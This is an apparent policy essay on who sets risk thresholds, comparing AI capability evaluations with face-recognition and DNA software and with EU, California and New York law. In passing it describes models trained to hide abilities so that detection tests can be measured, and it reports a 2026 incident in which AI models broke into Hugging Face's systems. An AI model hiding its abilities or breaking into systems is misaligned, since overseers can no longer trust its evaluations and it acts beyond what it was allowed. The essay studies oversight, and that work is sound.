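The first of the two invented probabilities depends on the model and OpenAI's definition. The second also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well defenders respond, so the evaluators would be much less sure of it. Koessler and colleagues warn that such estimates are highly unreliable, and their warning applies fully here. OpenAI might be able to defend only a range such as 0.1% to 10%, but that would still help a reader who had assumed the risk was either negligible or overwhelming.

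A probability that a model is over the threshold is a posterior, which forensic reformers don't want examiners to give. Their objection is weaker for AI evaluations. A fingerprint examiner shouldn't estimate the chance of guilt because the court has evidence the examiner hasn't seen, but evaluators at an AI company have seen nearly all the evidence there is, so nobody else is much better placed to choose a prior. The reformers' argument about weighing the harms of wrong decisions still applies, because knowing how to test a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear.

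### Why not report a likelihood ratio?

Reporting a likelihood ratio would let readers use their own priors, but evaluators have data for only one of the two probabilities it compares. They have many older models that caused no catastrophe, but no set of models known to be dangerous.

They could guess the other half, but the guess can determine the answer. Take the earlier example in which harmless models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that evaluators don't know the mean for dangerous models. These are the likelihood ratios for three exact scores:

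| Assumed mean for dangerous models | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 90 |

A score of 1 is weak evidence of danger under the first assumption but fairly good evidence of safety under the last. A score of 3 is evidence of danger under all three, though its strength varies more than sevenfold. An evaluator could publish a table like this, which is a small version of Lund and Iyer's pyramid, instead of a single ratio. Readers could then see which results depend on the assumption.

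More data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Successive models from one company share training data and methods, so they are not independent samples. Whether an ability is dangerous also depends partly on the defences in place when the company releases the model.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking narrower questions for which they can find or build both groups. They could train one set of models to hide an ability and another set that lacks it, then count how often a test flags models in each set. If the test flagged 45 of 50 models that were hiding the ability and 5 of 50 that lacked it, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 9 for hidden ability. The result would apply to real models only if they hid abilities in similar ways. As Kaur noted, laboratories already build reference models with dangerous abilities, so publishing how often a test flags those models might take very little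 work.

Evaluators can also make forecasts that someone can check later, such as whether a model will break into a particular kind of system. A verdict that a model "is Critical" can't be checked this way because nobody can observe it. Before releasing Astra in September, OpenAI could have forecast how often the model would get into a hardened network that outsiders had yet to build. People could then have compared the forecast with AISI's later results from its simulated company network.

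A suitable scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 5% to please the company raises the expected score to about 0.27.

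### But someone has to say yes or no

One objection to reporting the strength of the evidence without a verdict is that such a report is of little use to anyone who has to act on it. A company has to decide whether to release a model and whether to add a safeguard, and a filter that checks for dangerous requests has to allow or block each one within moments.

The process has to end in a decision, but evaluators don't have to make it, just as witnesses in a trial don't have to give a verdict. Evaluators can report the strength of the evidence, and whoever is responsible for the decision can then apply a cutoff to it. Safeguards also come in degrees. OpenAI initially let only a small group use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and a company can monitor a model more or less closely. The more options there are between doing nothing and cancelling a release, the more useful it is to know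 whether the probability is 10% or 60%.

A more serious worry is that a report without a verdict doesn't commit anyone to act. An executive who receives a range of 10% to 60% could use it to justify almost any decision, whereas a policy specifies what follows from a verdict of "Critical". To address this, a company could tie its commitments to the probability, for example by promising to add safeguards whenever the evaluators' estimate exceeds 5%.

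Evaluators who know about that promise may then feel the pressure that used to affect the verdict. They can lower an estimate from 6% to 4% without being dishonest, and checking the forecasts later won't reveal it, because a dozen models are far too few to show whether the estimate should have been 4% or 6%.

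## Is the threshold the responsibility of the tool's vendor or its user?

An evaluator who reports only the strength of the evidence leaves someone else to choose the cutoff. Face-recognition software, for example, gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the customer, often a police force, decides how high a score has to be to count as a match. The vendor usually supplies a default cutoff, so each side can blame the other when a match is wrong.

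### Amazon's 80% default

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face-recognition service that Amazon was marketing to police. The ACLU spent $12.33 to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

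*Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018) reports that the ACLU had kept Amazon's default "confidence threshold" of 80%. Amazon replied that this was the wrong setting for the task. *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) quotes a spokesperson who thought 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but said Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99% in a blog post. When Amazon repeated the test with a larger set of photos, it found no false matches.

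Amazon was right that a result at one cutoff doesn't show how the software performs at another. The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 of 535 members of Congress, a rate of 5.2%. If Amazon searched for the same 535 people and found no false matches, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the false match rate. But unless some members of Congress had photos in the database, neither test could show how many correct matches police would lose by using a 99% cutoff.

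The word "confidence" is also misleading, because the score measures how alike two faces look, not how likely the match is to be correct. All 28 of Rekognition's matches were wrong, though it gave each a confidence of at least 80%.

Amazon's reply is weaker as a defence of its own conduct, because Amazon had chosen the default threshold. A customer who never opened the settings would have had the same threshold as the ACLU, and one who asked for advice could have heard either 95% or 99%. Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) noted that nothing controlled how police used the system. Amazon could presumably have made 99% the default for police customers, or refused to show them matches below that level. Wood instead suggested that the government might reasonably specify the level police should use.

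Still, no vendor can choose a threshold that suits every customer, partly because larger databases produce more false matches. Suppose a police force had 300,000 photos, 12 times as many as the ACLU used, and the rate of false matches per comparison stayed the same. At the 80% setting, nearly half of all searches for people who weren't in the database would return a false match. Computer Weekly reported a similar effect in a 2023 British test of different software for live cameras. At one threshold, the software wrongly matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

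### The British police threshold

British police can compare a face from a security camera or phone with about 19 million photos taken in custody and held on the Police National Database. Cognitec supplies the software. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bought it and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test it.

The NPL photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among some 180,000 real custody photos. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photo of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these. But without a threshold, it will also return a list of strangers for anyone who isn't in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results at five thresholds:

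| Threshold | Correct match, person in database | Wrong match, person not in database | Wrong match, white men | Wrong match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

Most of the extra wrong matches from a lower threshold fall on some groups, so a match at the same setting is much weaker evidence when the person searched for belongs to one of those groups. At 0.75, a search for a Black woman is only about 2.6 times as likely to return a match if she is in the database as to return a wrong one if she isn't, compared with about 62 times for a white man.

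A stricter threshold removes this difference but creates a smaller one in miss rates. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Missing a suspect mostly hurts victims of crime, while a false match hurts the person whose custody photo comes up. The police also use the system to identify missing or dead people, and a miss there has different consequences.

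The NPL gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

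Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, and the fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a match doesn't show that. Even the strictest setting in the NPL's test kept 92% of correct matches. If the higher threshold did as well in real searches, at most about 15 searches in 100 had found the right person before the change (14/0.92), and at least 41 of the 56 that returned a match had returned only the wrong people. But the NPL used clear photos, and police often have blurred ones that score lower. If the higher threshold kept only half of the correct matches, up to 28 of the 56 could have included the right person, and the forces would have lost up to 14 good leads in every 100 searches.

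The police argue that a low threshold is acceptable because trained staff check every match. Two people are supposed to review each one, and officers must find other evidence before acting. If these checks always worked, a false match would do little harm beyond wasting an officer's time. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

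An inspection published in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that officers check matches reliably. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectorate found some investigators didn't know a match was "intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. A police force choosing a threshold has to consider how reliably its officers check matches in practice, as well as what they are trained to do.

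### Who is responsible for the setting now?

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2025) called the department the "provider" of the system and police forces its "users". In March 2026, Jones (2026) added that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches.

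The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that threshold was. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does say that, at the setting police use, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the person is in the database. In the NPL's table, a hit rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The summary gives no overall rate of false matches at that setting. The rate is probably well above the one in the NPL's test, because the real database is about 100 times as large.

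The latest search figures also suggest that the threshold is still fairly low. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That share was 14% under the stricter threshold of 2024 and 56% before it. A change in the kinds of photos police search for, or in what the figures cover, might explain part of the increase.

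Cognitec has some grounds for saying that others are at fault. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company had released version 5.9 with an upgraded algorithm by 2025, while the police were still using version 5.5. The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and says the new software can work without statistically significant bias at some settings. In March 2026 the software was still awaiting tests in real police work. Someone will have to choose its threshold from scratch, because a score of 0.80 from one company's algorithm doesn't mean the same as 0.80 from another's.

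Live cameras raise the same issue. In the 2023 test, the NPL found no significant ethnic imbalance at a threshold of 0.60, but Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that one began to appear at 0.58 and 0.56. A user can therefore invalidate a reassuring test result by changing the threshold slightly. Jones (2026) told Parliament in February that the Home Office had no threshold for an acceptable proportion of misidentifications.

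This may change. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, the government says it intends to create an independent body with powers to monitor the police and enforce standards.

### Two DNA programs and one sample

With face recognition, it is at least clear which number the user chose, but DNA software can make the vendor's and the user's choices hard to separate. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele analyse samples that may contain tiny amounts of DNA from several people and calculate a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed.

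In *Uncertainty in Probabilistic Genotyping of Low Template DNA* (2023), Thompson compared STRmix and TrueAllele results for the same evidence in an American federal case. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that the person had not contributed. But STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

One cause Thompson identified was a difference in analytical thresholds. A laboratory's equipment records DNA fragments as peaks on a chart, and very small peaks may be noise. A laboratory that uses STRmix chooses a height below which the program ignores peaks, while TrueAllele is designed to use weaker signals. The two programs also modelled the data differently and estimated different amounts of DNA from each person. TrueAllele relied on an ad hoc procedure at some locations on the genome.

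Small differences matter because the programs multiply the ratios from many locations. If the two programs' ratios differed by a factor of only 1.7 at each of 20 locations, their final answers would differ by a factor of about 40,000, which is close to the smallest gap between the results in this case (50,000).

The programs agreed about which hypothesis the evidence supported, but a ratio of 24 could easily leave a court in doubt, while a ratio of a million would settle most cases. Neither the vendor nor the laboratory can vouch for such a number alone, because it depends on both the vendor's model and the laboratory's threshold. Somebody has to test the combination on samples of known origin that resemble the evidence, as Thompson recommends.

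### What each side knows

The usual argument for letting the user choose the threshold is that the vendor and the user know different things. A vendor can test its software on millions of labelled photos and work out how the hit and false-alarm rates change with the threshold. It doesn't know how many of the people a user searches for are in the database, how well the user's staff check matches, or what the consequences of a mistake would be. Choosing a threshold requires this information, so the user seems the natural person to do it, provided the vendor supplies the error rates.

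In practice, both sides know less than this suggests. A vendor's error rates are measured on the photos it tested, and a police force with blurred images and a much larger database will get different rates. The Home Office provided the search software from 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, but did not commission the NPL's test until late 2023. So for years, users chose a threshold without an independent measurement of how it affected different groups.

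Users also know how errors affect them better than they know how errors affect other people. A police force notices when it loses a lead, and its officers can complain, as they did in 2024. People who come up as false matches may never find out. Their custody photos may be in the database only because the police failed to delete them, and the inspectors found that officers don't always record their searches. A force that counts a false match as an hour of wasted work will choose a much lower threshold than someone who has to explain to the police where they were on the night of a crime.

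Regulators can represent people in that position only if someone tells them about the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, learned of the bias in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

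It seems reasonable to hold the vendor responsible for the default threshold and for accurate error rates at a range of settings, and the user responsible for the setting it chooses and how it handles matches. A vendor shouldn't escape blame by recommending 99% in a blog post while shipping the product at 80%. A user who has seen the error rates and lowers the threshold anyway can't reasonably blame the software for the extra false matches. Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody gave the user usable error rates, as is the case in most AI evaluation.

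### Vendor and user in AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, who counts as the vendor depends on whether the tool in question is the test or the model:

| Party | If the tool is the test | If the tool is the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test maker, such as SecureBio or Irregular | Vendor | Outside tester |
| Model developer, such as OpenAI | User, who sets the cutoff | Vendor |
| Business customer | Reader of the results | User |
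| Government | Reader, and sometimes a test maker | User, and protector of the public |
| People harmed by misuse | Neither | Neither |

When OpenAI applies its own cutoff to Astra's score on SecureBio's virology questions, SecureBio is the test's vendor and OpenAI is its user. OpenAI chose the cutoff and how to count refusals, much as a police force chooses a setting on Rekognition.

However, OpenAI also makes and sells the model it is testing. In Britain, Cognitec wrote the software, the NPL tested it and a chief constable chose the threshold. If Cognitec had decided how many false matches its own product could make and still pass, few people would have trusted the result. A developer that applies its own cutoff to an outside group's test is in a similar position, because it can influence the conclusion even if it has no influence over the questions.

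Developers don't always choose in their own favour. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity although Irregular's results were mixed, and it could also draw on its own trials. Test makers would set cutoffs with less information, because each sees only one set of results, while the developer sees them all and knows what safeguards it plans to add. A company that disliked a strict cutoff could also hire a different test maker.

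Test makers also know less about their tests than face-recognition vendors can know about their software. Amazon could base its 99% recommendation on measured error rates. The NPL could produce its table because it knew whether each volunteer was in the database. SecureBio can't produce a similar table for its virology test because it has no set of models known to be dangerous.

### Can customers choose for themselves?

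Business customers are the users of a released model, and they often know things the developer doesn't, such as how common dangerous requests are on their own systems. Suppose a developer's filter catches 90% of dangerous biology requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a public chatbot where one request in 1,000 is dangerous, about 8% of flagged requests would be dangerous. At a vaccine company where one request in 100,000 is dangerous, less than 0.1% of flagged requests would be. The company would have good reason to ask for a less sensitive filter.

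But the developer can't easily check a customer's estimate of its base rate, and a customer who wants fewer interruptions has an incentive to understate it. If the customer is wrong, most of the harm could fall on other people. The developer therefore has reason to keep control of the threshold and relax it only for customers it has vetted.

Customers have a stronger claim to choose the cutoff when they would bear the harm themselves. A company that gives a coding agent access to its own files knows what those files are worth and how good its backups are, so it can judge how often the agent may make mistakes before losing access. The developer could publish the agent's failure rates in different situations and let each customer decide. A cautious customer could demand a lower failure rate than a careless one, and each would bear most of the consequences of its choice.

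Leaving the threshold to the user doesn't work for the decision to release a model that could help with a serious attack. A hospital that doesn't use the model could still be attacked by someone who does, and it can't protect itself by choosing a stricter setting. People wrongly matched by police software don't choose its threshold either, but a false match affects a limited number of people at a time, and the police can raise the threshold again within weeks. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo the damage already done. If it has published the model's weights, the files needed to run the model, it can't reliably withdraw the model at all.

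## Should developers, evaluators or governments set the line?

People who never use a model can't choose how safe it has to be, so they depend on governments to choose for them. Governments have so far mostly left that choice to developers. The European Union, California and New York all require the largest developers to have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but none specifies the capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

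### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, broadly the large-scale harms that only such models could cause. Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

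Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must define measurable capability tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must justify its tiers, allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining in detail why it judged the risk acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold.

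The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide this themselves, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near. This protection is limited, because a provider has to confirm its framework only two weeks before a release and can update it later. It could still move a tier at a late stage, though it would have to record how and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

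California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. One is how the developer defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can start using a new threshold before disclosing or explaining it.

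New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's sentence on thresholds almost word for word, except that it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

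| | EU code and AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the thresholds | The provider | The developer | The developer |
| What needs a justification | The tiers, and the decision on each model | Material changes to the framework | Material changes to the framework |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments |
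| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

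These laws do contain some numbers. New York's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A risk threshold combines a level of harm with a probability. Legislators specified the harm but not the probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

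Even this half could make a difference, because OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A capability threshold designed to prevent harm on that scale could be too high to catch a model that might help someone kill 60 people.

### Held to their own words

California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but a weak framework does not by itself break the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the requirement to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to meet this requirement when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to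 enforcing California's laws.

Laws of this kind give developers a reason to write vague thresholds. If a company promises to delay any model that scores above 54% on a certain test, anyone who sees the score can tell whether it kept its promise. But a prosecutor enforcing a promise to delay a model that gives "significant" help would first have to establish what "significant" means. The European code is better protected against this because its tiers must be measurable and the AI Office can question the justification for them.

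The American penalties are also small. New York's amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could reach €600 million. But the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". If those are not enough, it plans to use its powers, which include demanding access to a model and having it withdrawn from the market.

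Neither American law provides for regular outside checks. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, among the provisions legislators removed from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. New York's final version also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without audits, enforcement of SB 53 will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

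*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more sympathetic. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better rules later, and as a first step that California will need to strengthen. This is a fair defence of a law less than a year old, but it depends on whether the published frameworks contain anything specific enough to learn from.

### What developers know

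The best argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they have the evidence. They see every test result and near miss, and they can replace a test as soon as it stops being useful. If a legislature had written OpenAI's biology cutoffs into law in 2025, it would now be enforcing some that OpenAI no longer trusts.

The EU has already had trouble with a threshold it set. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on the final version, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or consider one based partly on capabilities. A threshold that flags hundreds of models under rules written for a few companies produces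 many false alarms, and regulators have to spend time on each.

California's legislators made the opposite mistake. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards the omission as an error. New York's law could easily leave out a similar incident. It requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than a billion dollars would probably be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

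So governments can set lines badly in both directions. But developers' speed is an advantage only if they use it. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, then applied that label to several models without having done so. Developers can also quickly loosen a threshold that has become inconvenient, and they have reason to, since declaring it crossed can be very expensive for them.

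The European code tries to deal with this conflict of interest inside the company. A provider can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by, among other things, giving the job of monitoring risk management to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This seems worth copying, though this person would still work for the same chief executive and might own shares in the company.

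### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. They encourage companies to experiment with their own risk thresholds, but argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define them.

An example shows why the division makes sense. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. If 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, AI may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. If safeguards keep 18 of those groups from getting any useful help, the limit for each of the other two is 1 in 20,000.

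Intelligence agencies probably know more than AI companies about how many groups are trying to cause mass death, while companies know more about what their models and safeguards can do. But neither can determine from this knowledge alone whether 1 in 10,000 is the right limit, because that depends on how people weigh the benefits of AI against a small chance of mass death. An elected government has a much better claim to decide that than a company that profits from AI.

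If a government set such a limit, developers would still have the difficult job of showing that their models meet it. Nobody could confirm by experiment that a model stays below 1 in 20,000, because by the rule of three, about 60,000 novices would have to attempt the whole task with the model's help and all fail. Developers would still have to use substitutes, such as tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and argue about how the scores relate to the limit. But they would be arguing about whether they had met the government's standard, whereas at present they also choose the standard themselves.

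Koessler and colleagues also list drawbacks. A company that must stay below a numerical limit has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the estimates wrong. In the example, a company could double the permitted help just by assuming 10 groups of attackers instead of 20. This is a good reason for the government to supply the number of groups along with the limit.

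At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and governments said they intended to identify such thresholds too. The European code comes closest to what Koessler and colleagues wanted, because it requires providers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and explain why the result is acceptable. But providers can give a label such as "moderate" as an estimate, and they still choose what is acceptable.

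Most companies have not chosen a number either. In its 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. It found that one of the most widespread gaps was the failure to state in numbers how much risk is tolerable. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

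The low scores partly reflect SaferAI's own view that risk tolerance should be stated as a number, which a company could reasonably dispute while risk estimates are so unreliable. But a company that rejects numbers still has to explain how much risk it considers too much, and few frameworks do that even in words.

### What experts prefer

The largest survey on this question is by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford. They invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them answered the questions about who should set thresholds:

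| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer limits | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The least popular statement in the survey was that companies alone should set thresholds. California and New York nevertheless later passed laws that come close to that arrangement. The laws require companies to publish their thresholds and keep to them, but give nobody else a say in where the thresholds are set.

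The support for panels is harder to interpret, because people can easily agree that everyone should be involved when the question doesn't mention what happens if the panel's members disagree. A panel of companies, campaigners and officials would still need a rule for reaching a decision, and whoever had the casting vote would in effect set the line. Participants were almost exactly neutral about the more specific proposal that governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds within them, which is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

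Participants were more united about the problems, strongly agreeing that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Private-sector participants were less supportive than others of having companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33), and were slightly opposed to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70). Only about a fifth of participants came from the private sector, so these differences are rough estimates.

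The experts were also not a random sample, and they answered before any of the legal duties described here applied. Schuett and colleagues warn that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it included no question about whether they are.

### Outside evaluators as judges

Participants rated the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds highest of all 98 (1.56). When asked who should check whether a model has crossed one, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They rated auditors who might lack accreditation lower still (0.46).

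Anthropic also wants third parties to have the final say on developers' safety arguments, but it won't bind itself alone to the strictest standards because less careful companies might then take the lead. This is a serious argument against one company acting alone, but it also supports a law that applies to all of them, since no company would then fall behind its competitors by obeying it. OpenAI now seems to hold a similar view. It opposed SB 53 at first, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

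The most detailed plan for outside checks is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and several colleagues published in January 2026. It proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information so they can test companies' claims about safety and security. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits at the lowest to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive its auditors.

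Audits would address the complaint that nobody verifies compliance with SB 53, but they would help much less with the choice of threshold. An auditor can confirm that a model scored 45% against a cutoff of 54%. If the threshold is "significant" help, however, the auditor has to decide what that means, and would then be setting the line with no more authority than the developer. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation could reduce that problem if auditors can lose it for passing models they should have flagged.

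Governments could do some of the evaluating themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, even though it has no regulation to enforce. The usual objection is that governments lack the staff. The experts behind the European code's safety chapter credit the institute's success to headhunting and unusually high pay for technical staff, and they urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. New York plans to charge large developers for the office that oversees them, and that money could pay for similar expertise.

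People with no ties to the industry will be hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither is evidence of bias. But AI companies want to hire many of the people who are qualified to write rules for those companies.

### The arguments of late 2026

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this last part was "not precise enough" and would be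 rewritten.

A government that has to go to court would need to persuade a judge that danger was at least more likely than not, and also that it was imminent. In the earlier example, a developer who acted unless danger could be ruled out caught 92 of 100 dangerous models, but only 46 if danger had to be more likely than not. A government could therefore know that a model was quite likely to be dangerous and still be unable to stop it.

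Blocking a model can destroy a great deal of value, and a government with wide discretion could abuse that discretion, for example to punish a company it disliked. Courts exist partly to prevent such abuse. But a law could protect companies in other ways, such as by letting the government block a model for a few weeks on weak evidence and requiring strong evidence for a longer block.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

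This plan would move part of the decision from companies to the state, but someone would still have to set thresholds for when training is risky and how much stronger a model must be to trigger the wait. If the law left those thresholds to developers, as current laws do, the state's new powers would be much weaker than they look.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts bills about its own products. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a federal law that overrode stricter state laws would free them from some obligations.

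Sacks's objection fits other parts of the plan less well. A waiting period would mainly affect companies whose models are improving fastest, including Anthropic, and lawmakers could exempt small developers by revenue, as California and New York have done. The objection also applies to the present system. Companies that write their own thresholds, interpret them and decide when a model has crossed them already have more control over their rules than most captured regulators would give them. Whether a new law improved or worsened this would depend on who could set and change the definitions.

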